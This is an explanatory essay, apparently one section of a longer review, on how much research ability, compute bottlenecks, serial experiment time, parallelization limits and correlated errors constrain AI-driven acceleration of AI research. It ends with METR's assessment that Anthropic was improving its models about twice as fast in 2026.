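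Davidson and Houlden allow more than proportional returns at an earlier step, where doubling effective training compute has the same effect as quadrupling the amount of labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose higher values of r than Davidson in their 2025 forecast because they gave more weight to jumps in the quality of AI researchers. In Tadepalli's model, making AI more capable can yield more than adding any number of copies, because AI can't do some tasks until it improves.

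Effective training compute is the only one of these quantities that companies can estimate without first judging how good an AI system is at research. Both models that give a figure on that scale assume less than proportional returns. Before either model's limits take effect, a thousandfold increase makes research about 60 times as fast in Davidson and Houlden's model and about six times as fast through better research taste in the AI Futures Model.

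Better measurements of how well AI systems do research would narrow the gap, but few exist. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, the nonprofit METR's test of AI research skills, consists of small, isolated tasks such as adapting GPT-2, while real projects can involve millions of lines of code.

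## How far do experiments, computing power and waiting time limit a better researcher?

In October 2024, Dario Amodei proposed that people discuss "the marginal returns to intelligence" and asked which other factors limit progress once intelligence is very high. In AI research, the obvious candidates are the computing power and time that experiments take. Benjamin Jones's model of research, introduced in the first section, gives a way to work out how much such factors matter.

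### Tasks that machines can and cannot do

The machines in Jones's model include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of these bottlenecks and works like ρ in Ahmadpoor and Jones's formula for teams. Progress depends on an average of the output of all the tasks, and the weakest tasks reduce that average more when θ is lower. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic average.

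When machines get slightly better, a laboratory can do the same work for less money and spend the savings on more research. The immediate percentage gain in research therefore equals the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of research spending.

In rich countries, roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. As machines improve, the laboratory spends less of its budget on them and more on people, so each further improvement matters less. The next table shows the immediate effect of larger improvements when θ is −1 and machines initially account for a third of spending.

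| Improvement in machines | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | 2.25 times |

Even this is optimistic for AI, because much of the spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, unlimited ability at them would speed up progress by just 44 per cent.

The same formula applies to people. If researchers account for the other two thirds of spending, κ is about 0.67 at first. Doubling every researcher's ability without raising their pay would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Unlimited ability would make it only nine times as fast, because the equipment would be no better.

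Much larger gains are possible if machines take over more tasks. Take a laboratory with a fixed budget that has so far relied entirely on people, and let θ be −1. A harmonic average works like a project whose tasks follow one another, since the times they take add up. If machines become unlimitedly good at half the tasks, those tasks take no time, and the project takes half as long. The laboratory can also move its staff to the other half, where twice as many people finish each task in half the time. Progress is therefore at most four times as fast. If machines do nine tenths of the tasks, the project is ten times as fast, and each remaining task has ten times as many people, so the limit is 100 times:

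maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of tasks that machines do)²

This assumes that staff can switch tasks freely and do not get in each other's way. If nobody could switch, the limits would be only 2 and 10. They also depend heavily on θ:

| θ | Limit with machines doing half the tasks | Limit with machines doing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| −1 | 4 times | 100 times |
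| −2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Only the weakest task counts | 2 times | 10 times |

Tadepalli's limits in the previous section, about six and 370 times, come from a formula of the same form, with slightly weaker bottlenecks than those at θ = −1.

In Jones's model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at them. He considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and uses them for half its tasks. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people still do, however able it was. Machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now if AI took over 60 per cent of those tasks, and ten times as productive if it took over 80 per cent. Amodei's essay imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems thinking much faster than people. Jones concludes that if θ is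 −1 and most human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even this would not speed up progress tenfold.

His value for θ comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones, who found about −1 in the median field. But they measured how the citation records of a team's members combine, and tasks may combine differently. Jones also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. Yet economics has not sped up in proportion. That is weak evidence for a low θ, because regression is only a small part of economics. If it made up 5 per cent of the work, making it a million times faster would only double the rate of progress even at a θ of zero, where there is no upper limit on how much one faster task can speed up progress.

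The limits will differ between fields. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, so very able AI could speed it up enormously. Drug development and particle physics are more limited because they need many physical experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can be very large.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

Jones's laboratory can move money from one input to another, but an AI company can't quickly get more chips, because building factories and data centres takes years. Experiments already use much of its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models.

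If research ability and computing power are substitutes, more of one can make up for a lack of the other. A better researcher with few chips might, for example, replace a hundred rough tests with five well-designed ones. If they are complements, each is of little use without the other, and even brilliant researchers would achieve little without chips to test their ideas.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

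Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which made labour and computing power look like strong substitutes.

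They then tried a second version, in which the important input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that staff could not replace these experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

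The data are too poor to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed, from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computing power. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, but the second version is meant to show how companies respond when that number changes. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

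The estimates also treat all labour as equally good, so even an accurate σ would describe the effect of a company hiring more people, not of its people becoming more able.

The two versions differ on how better software affects experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten test runs the size of its best model, and a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient. The company can now run twenty tests of models as good as that one. But if its next flagship model will use as much computing power as the last, the company can still run only ten tests of that size. More efficient software therefore relieves the shortage of computing power for experiments only if the smaller tests are informative enough.

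### Does fixed computing power put a ceiling on progress?

If labour and computing power are complements, there is a limit to how fast progress can be until a company gets more chips. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out this objection and then disputes it. He uses another generalised average:

speed of progress = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

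L is cognitive labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 at the start, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. If ρ is below zero, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with C fixed the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or about 30 times the original speed, however many AI researchers the company has and however able they are.

Researchers at Epoch AI had raised the objection using a study of American manufacturing, which implies a ρ of about −0.4. The next table shows how fast progress would be under different values of ρ.

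| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 316 times | No limit |

A leading AI developer's research workforce could realistically grow a thousandfold or more. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the AI researchers would need chips too, leaving fewer for experiments.

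Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, which would put the ceiling at 30 or more times the present speed. He thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible, because very able researchers could improve many things, from the design of experiments to the code that runs them. Washing-machine factories offer fewer such opportunities, so figures from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research.

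The bottleneck may also weaken over time. When a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the workers get in each other's way at first, but the factory eventually reorganises to make use of them. Accordingly, long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero than short-run ones. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise similarly in days or weeks. They also need only one good route to better AI, so if large experiments require too much computing power, they can pursue a route that needs fewer of them.

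His reply most relevant to ability is that the economic estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of having better ones. A better researcher can learn more from the experiments the company already runs, while an additional average researcher may need more experiments to be useful.

He also points out that the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while forecasts need to cover increases of a thousandfold or more. In the formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.40 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. Almost nobody could measure that difference, yet a ρ of −0.2 means that adding labour can make progress at most about 30 times as fast, while a ρ of 0 sets no limit.

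A commenter on Davidson's essay objected to the formula's assumption that labour and computing power are equally important at the start, whatever the company has. Suppose a company had today's computers but only one slow researcher. Under that assumption, and with a ρ of −0.4, the formula would imply, absurdly, that no number of brilliant colleagues could make progress more than about six times as fast as that researcher does alone.

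The ceiling depends heavily on that assumption. With a ρ of −0.2, it is 243 times the original speed if computing power initially accounts for a third of research effort, but only about eight times if it accounts for two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, which would suggest the lower ceiling if companies divide their spending efficiently.

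Fixed computing power can also stop progress from accelerating even when there is no ceiling. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r, the return to R&D, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If labour contributes a third of research effort and only labour grows, the effective return is a third as large, or 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows. If better software also proportionally increases the number of useful experiments researchers can run, the full return applies. The dispute therefore again depends on whether small experiments are informative enough.

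Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without more hardware. His estimate allows for the bottleneck of limited computing power, on which Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

Experiments would provide better evidence than company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers could reveal a severe bottleneck, but would be too imprecise to distinguish a ρ of −0.2 from a ρ of 0. Researchers could also check how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, though only the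 richest companies could test this at full scale.

### Learning more from each experiment

Computing power limits researchers less when they have good research taste, because they learn more from each experiment on average. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments a month and 20 of them are useful. If its researchers chose experiments well enough that 40 were useful, the company would learn twice as much with the same chips.

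If 20 of 100 experiments are useful now, better selection can raise that number at most fivefold, to all 100. If only one were useful, the limit would be a hundredfold. The possible gain from better selection therefore depends on how many experiments are wasted now. Researchers might also find experiments that teach them more than today's useful ones do, which would raise the limit.

Stopping bad experiments early also helps. If the company abandoned each of the 80 failures a tenth of the way through, the month's work would need only 28 per cent as much computing power. But this gain overlaps with the gain from choosing better experiments, since a researcher who never chose a bad one would have nothing to stop.

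Able researchers can also learn from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can predict how a large model will behave from tests a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if more able researchers can make do with smaller tests, their ability substitutes for additional chips.

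Some effects may not show up in small tests at all. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but warn that such tests may reveal little about what works as the largest models keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 a year at small scale. If so, some of the most valuable improvements are hard to detect in small experiments.

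Even a perfect researcher needs some data. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations, so nobody can be sure of finding the right one among a thousand with fewer than ten such experiments. Existing knowledge may rule out some explanations beforehand, but much of it came from earlier experiments. Researchers probably develop their taste in research ideas through experiments too, by seeing which ideas work, and that taste may become outdated as the technology changes. A shortage of computing power could therefore limit how quickly they improve their taste, because they could run fewer experiments.

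### Steps that have to wait

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not necessarily make each one finish sooner. Trammell says that experiments have "serial depth", because some of their computations need the results of earlier ones. In training, for example, each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the previous one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that some problems, including physical simulations and some mathematical reasoning, need a sequence of steps that cannot be run efficiently in parallel.

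Waiting limits faster researchers more than better ones. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with a week of thinking and a three-week experiment, for a total of 40 weeks. A researcher who could think infinitely fast would still need 30 weeks. One who thinks at normal speed but chooses experiments well enough to need only five rounds would finish in 20.

A company can sometimes save time by using more computing power. If each of the ten rounds tests two options and keeps the better one, the project needs 20 experiments. To finish in a single round, the company would have to run 2^10, or 1,024, experiments at once, one for each combination of options. This soon becomes impossible as the number of choices grows. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible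 models, far too many to store, let alone test.

According to Chan and colleagues, the longest waits are probably for full training runs, which can take three months or more. If a company spent nine months on research and three on training for each new model, instant research would let it produce four models a year instead of one. It could go faster by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, or by making training more efficient. But it would save no time if it used the more efficient methods to train a more capable model for the same three months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these waits would slow progress.

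### How many researchers can work at once?

The usual equation for progress puts no upper limit on its speed. If λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many researchers could make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell thinks this is clearly wrong. Like the robot factory in his earlier example, a field can use only so much research effort at once.

He solves this by adding another input, parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the real production line. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents would also count. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the parallelization technology.

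The limit can rise as this technology improves. Trammell thinks it has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the limit. Automation could change this by suddenly adding many researchers. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this to give the limit a large one-time increase, but not to remove it.

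Progress after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models still apply. If it improves more slowly than their number grows, but fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady percentage growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

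The equation from earlier sections can illustrate these cases. Let p be the percentage by which parallelization technology improves when software improves by 1 per cent, and let the number of AI researchers grow in proportion to software. When the technology is the scarcer input, leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = A^(λp − (1−φ))

Progress then accelerates only if r times p is greater than one. The next table uses λ = 0.6 and 1 − φ = 0.4, so r = 1.5.

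| p | Length of each doubling of software compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 13% shorter |
| 0.8 | 5% shorter |
| 0.67 | The same |
| 0.5 | 7% longer |

An estimate of r from historical data is therefore not enough to predict an acceleration. In Trammell's model too, progress will not keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power if r is below one. If r is above one, the outcome also depends on p, which hardly anyone has studied.

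Trammell's limit applies to the number of researchers, and he notes that AI could also speed up research by developing better taste. A researcher who needs fewer rounds can finish sooner without dividing the work among more people. But the remaining rounds still take time, so greater ability cannot remove the limit completely.

He proposes an experiment to measure how much AI research can happen in parallel. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work for a fixed period on a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. The results would show when additional agents start to duplicate work or spend too much effort on coordination, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Losses from duplication and coordination would be hard to separate from the slowdown that occurs because the remaining improvements get harder to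 find as the agents make progress.

The history of improvements to NanoGPT could also help show whether researchers had to find them in order. If each improvement works regardless of the others, a large enough group could have found them all at once, but not if many of them help only after earlier ones are in place. Repeating Trammell's experiment with the same number of agents but more capable models would measure the return to ability, provided every group had the same computing power and time.

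## Does evidence about human researchers carry over to AI researchers?

Findings about bottlenecks and duplicated effort should carry over to AI researchers better than any other findings about human researchers, because these limits come from the work rather than the people doing it. A three-month training run takes just as long when an AI system starts it, and a second discovery of the same algorithm is worth no more if AI systems made both.

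Findings about the overhead of adding team members carry over poorly to AI researchers, because much of that overhead comes from how slowly people learn and talk. Findings about gaps between individuals also carry over poorly. The 29-fold gap in productivity between similar professors partly reflects reputations and well-run laboratories that took decades to build. The gap between two generations of AI systems depends on how companies train them, and there is no reason to expect it to match the gap between two professors.

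### Copies that need no training

A new copy of an AI system starts with all the original's knowledge. In the earlier example of Brooks's law, training five recruits stretched the last four weeks of a project to 4.4. Adding five copies that needed no training would cut those four weeks to two.

Adding copies doesn't lower average ability either, whereas a field that hires more people may have to accept weaker ones. Copies may also need fewer colleagues. The problem in the earlier example takes at least three people because it draws on thirty textbooks, but one AI system could know all thirty. Trammell adds that AI systems will presumably not leave to start competing companies, which in some economic models would speed up technological progress tremendously.

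All of this suggests a higher λ for AI researchers than for human ones. But identical copies come to know different things as they work on different problems, and keeping up with each other takes time. Suppose reading another copy's log takes 1 per cent as long as the work it describes. If every copy reads every log, each spends a third of its time reading in a group of 50 and over 90 per cent in a group of 1,000. AI systems can therefore work in much larger groups than people can, but they still have to divide the work so that each copy can ignore most of the others.

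Memory is another difficulty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop for AI researchers and policy experts, notes that AI systems can use only their training data and whatever someone supplies for the task at hand, while people keep learning throughout their careers. A new copy of an AI system begins with far more knowledge than a human recruit, but it may gain less from a year on the job.

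### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies also have the same blind spots, so large numbers of them are less useful. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Even AI systems from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If c is the correlation between forecasters' errors, averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

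effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

| Forecasters | Effective number if c = 0.2, as for people | Effective number if c = 0.77, as for the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

Copies of a single model are probably even more alike. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. In one data set, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

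Research depends more on finding one good idea than on averaging many. If the quality of AI systems' ideas were as strongly correlated as those forecasting errors, the best of 1,000 ideas would be about as good as the best of ten independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the best of 1,000 would be as good as the best of more than 300 independent ideas. But nobody has shown that the quality of research ideas is correlated in the same way as forecasting errors.

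A reliable test of the results could reduce the damage from shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. When several models got a question wrong, 87 per cent of them on average chose the same wrong option. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so choosing answers with a perfect test would have beaten both the vote and the best model. But that figure overstates the group's ability. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7 per cent of the time. A research problem has no short list of options, so a group whose members think alike may never propose the right answer.

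Human fields can also draw on outsiders. After eminent life scientists died, newcomers from other fields produced much of the most influential work in those scientists' subfields. A company that staffs every project with copies of one system has no such newcomers. Trammell calls this lack of diversity a severe limitation today but expects it to be temporary. Neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, so further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

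### When a good average hides a weak step

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so a person's average score gives some idea of their weakest skill. The abilities of AI systems are less even. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each takes a person a week. An AI system does nine of them in half a week each but needs ten weeks for the last. Its speed averages 1.8 times the person's across the steps, but it takes 14.5 weeks to finish the project instead of ten.

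| Change to the AI system | Time to finish the project |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 weeks |
| Ten times as fast at the nine steps it does well | 10.5 weeks |
| As fast as a person at the step it does badly | 5.5 weeks |

The return to greater ability can therefore be small for years and then suddenly large. This is hard to predict from data on people, because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. A company could also get the 5.5 weeks immediately by having a person do the last step, which is one reason to expect AI companies to keep human researchers for some time.

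In AI research, the weak steps may be the ones that tests rarely cover. Toner and colleagues distinguish tasks that are easy to specify and grade from "messy" ones, which depend on a lot of context, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. Messy tasks are hard to specify and grade, so tests of AI rarely include them. As of their January 2026 report, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting a research direction.

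*State of play of AI progress*, an essay from 2025, argues that these untested skills matter most. It says that AI researchers spend much of their time looking through data, developing intuitions and deciding on large training runs by hunch, while AI systems are getting better at raising scores on narrow measures. The essay also doubted whether AI can make discoveries, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made those doubts outdated. These results are weaker evidence about hunches, because a proof is unusually easy to check.

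More evidence may not settle the matter before AI automates most research, because each side could explain away the other's evidence. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected rapid progress pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI can do. Sceptics replied that those tasks are the ones that are easy to specify and check, so automating them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

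### Beyond the best human researcher

In the AI Futures Model, a researcher about three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median research taste. If the pattern continued, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's (3.7^(9/3)).

If taste is normally distributed on this scale, the best of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above the median, so no one would have taste beyond that level. One commentator, who did the calculation after talking to the modellers, said they had no idea whether the answer was right. The modellers responded that the model's limit on taste slows the growth of taste beyond the human range.

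Even good data on people would not show what happens at nine standard deviations. The three curves in the next table all give the top researcher 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

| Effect of each further standard deviation | Taste at the 90th percentile | Taste at the 99.9th percentile | Taste nine standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount | 2.2 | 3.7 | 9 |
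| Multiplies taste by the same factor, 1.55 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 50 |
| Multiplies taste by a factor that rises slowly, from 1.46 to 2.06 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 140 |

No survey of researchers could distinguish the last two curves, even though they differ almost threefold at nine standard deviations. Using the AI Futures Model's median values and ignoring its limit on taste, an AI system would need about 20,000 times as much effective training compute to go from the level of a top researcher to nine standard deviations.

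The true curve could be flatter than the model's because choosing experiments better stops helping once all of them are useful. Some results may also be impossible for even the ablest researcher to predict. The curve could be steeper if AI systems solved problems that no human can, since making a new kind of discovery possible is worth more than speeding up an old kind.

Research output could rise steeply with ability at some levels of ability and much less at others. In Kremer's model, a project succeeds only if every step does, so raising workers' reliability from 90 to 99 per cent makes a 50-step project about 120 times as likely to succeed. Raising it from 99 to 100 per cent makes success only 1.65 times as likely.

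Go shows that an AI system can go far beyond the best human, but it is poor evidence of how fast research ability could grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the example in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). AlphaGo Zero started without any record of human games and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. But a Go program can play millions of games, each with a clear result, while a company testing a new way to train a large model may wait months for one result.

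### Yudkowsky's case for large returns

The "proportionality thesis", named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is the idea that a given increase in intelligence lets a system design others that are more intelligent by the same amount. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the returns to greater intelligence are probably large enough for AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate.

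Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made brains more efficient, natural selection could have saved energy by shrinking them. Instead they grew, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took much longer to evolve than the one before. He adds that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive as an average person without having a brain twice as large. He takes this as a sign that factors other than brain size can make a scientist far more productive.

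This argument shows that returns to intelligence stayed positive during human evolution, but not how large they would be in research. Natural selection acts on the number of surviving children, which can differ from research output. Von Neumann, for example, was an exceptional researcher but had only one child. His research record also reflects only the return to one person's ability, and nobody knows how much abler he was than his colleagues on a scale that would give an exponent relating ability to output.

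Yudkowsky himself discusses another weakness in the comparison with chimpanzees. Much of humanity's advantage may come from language, which lets millions of people build on each other's knowledge. If so, that gain can happen only once. He finds it implausible that such a young species has already passed every threshold of this kind. That is a reasonable guess, but not evidence that greater ability would bring another gain as large.

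Yudkowsky also thinks that people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. If his opponents had been AI systems, they could have copied the skills of their best member. But Yudkowsky notes that the group played far better than any of its members could alone, so having more people did help. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the group's online discussions, and concedes that this substantially weakens the example.

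Even Yudkowsky guesses, in his reply to Chollet, that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast. That implies an elasticity of about 0.57, the same as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

### Hanson's many small contributions

The economist Robin Hanson believes that progress comes mostly from many small innovations by many people. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a blog post from 2011, he cites research on innovation in support and adds that large innovations usually need many small ones before they are useful. He attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture, which let people accumulate insights without any great change in how their brains worked. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that progress, as measured by citations, does not come in large lumps in any academic field.

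Robin Hanson doubts, based on history, that one new factor will greatly speed up growth. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he counts only three sudden and lasting increases in overall growth over the past few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

Hanson argues against the claim that one small project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks, and his evidence bears more on that claim than on how much research output rises with ability. Suppose a technology needs 1,000 small improvements, each taking a researcher a month to find. If every researcher took half a month instead, the technology would advance twice as fast, even though each improvement would matter no more than before.

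Hanson's history could support the opposite conclusion. If better sharing caused all three increases in growth, AI systems that can copy each other's knowledge might cause a fourth. He calls the historical pattern weak evidence and accepts that AI's ability to redesign minds would be new.

In an email that appears in Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re* (1998), Hanson argued that if a few big insights explained most progress in AI, anyone could become nearly as good as the experts by reading one page. Since nobody can, expertise must consist of many little insights that take years to acquire. This is a good argument against expecting a single breakthrough, but it also means copying an expert AI system would save all those years.

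### Chollet's case from the history of science

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its surroundings. MIRI quotes his claim that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also wrote that if intelligence alone brought great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving major unsolved problems, and he believed they weren't.

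The studies of inventors and university departments described earlier support Chollet on the importance of surroundings, but they don't show that ability matters little in good surroundings. If output equals ability multiplied by the quality of a researcher's surroundings, someone in the jungle produces almost nothing, yet doubling ability still doubles output in any surroundings. An AI researcher would also begin with the scientific literature and a company's computers, unlike a child in the jungle.

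In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet also argues that science as a whole consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only linear progress. He relies on work by Michael Nielsen in which experts' ratings of the importance of past discoveries showed no acceleration over a century or more. Chollet blames the growing difficulty of problems, the cost of equipment, the time it takes to learn a field and the effort of keeping more researchers informed. He expects the same obstacles to slow AI, though he calls this an intuition and not a proof.

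Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear, but he blames scientific bureaucracy, which he thinks a single AI system would avoid. This explanation also goes further than the evidence supports, and in 2013 he admitted that the sociology of science was not really his field.

The history of science provides little evidence about κ, because the number of scientists grew enormously over the past century while their ability probably changed much less. The record therefore mainly reflects the effects of adding researchers and of problems getting harder. Some of the friction on Chollet's list, such as the time it takes to learn a field, would affect AI systems much less than people.

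The pattern Chollet describes, exponential effort with linear progress, doesn't rule out an acceleration either. Computer chips fit it if each doubling of density counts as one unit of progress, yet their return to R&D, r, is about 6. If research effort had grown in proportion to density, with nothing else holding progress back, progress would have accelerated. Chips would also fit the pattern if the number of researchers had needed to double 50 times for the 25 doublings of density, but r would then be 0.5, and progress would slow down even with effort growing in proportion to density.

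## Has research sped up as AI systems have become more capable?

Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year and a half, and AI probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this. AI companies have also been using much more AI in their research, so a faster pace may come from the amount of AI they use as well as from how capable it is.

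### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

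METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR also had scores for unreleased models. It could place these models on the same timeline as released ones by using the day when most employees got access to them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

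| Estimate | Growth of the index compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

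Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a jump alone hard to believe. Part of the gain could still be a jump, because dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the data quite well.

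METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace of research has doubled, this means it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

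Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the figure of 80 per cent. METR's staff also did not try the unreleased models themselves.

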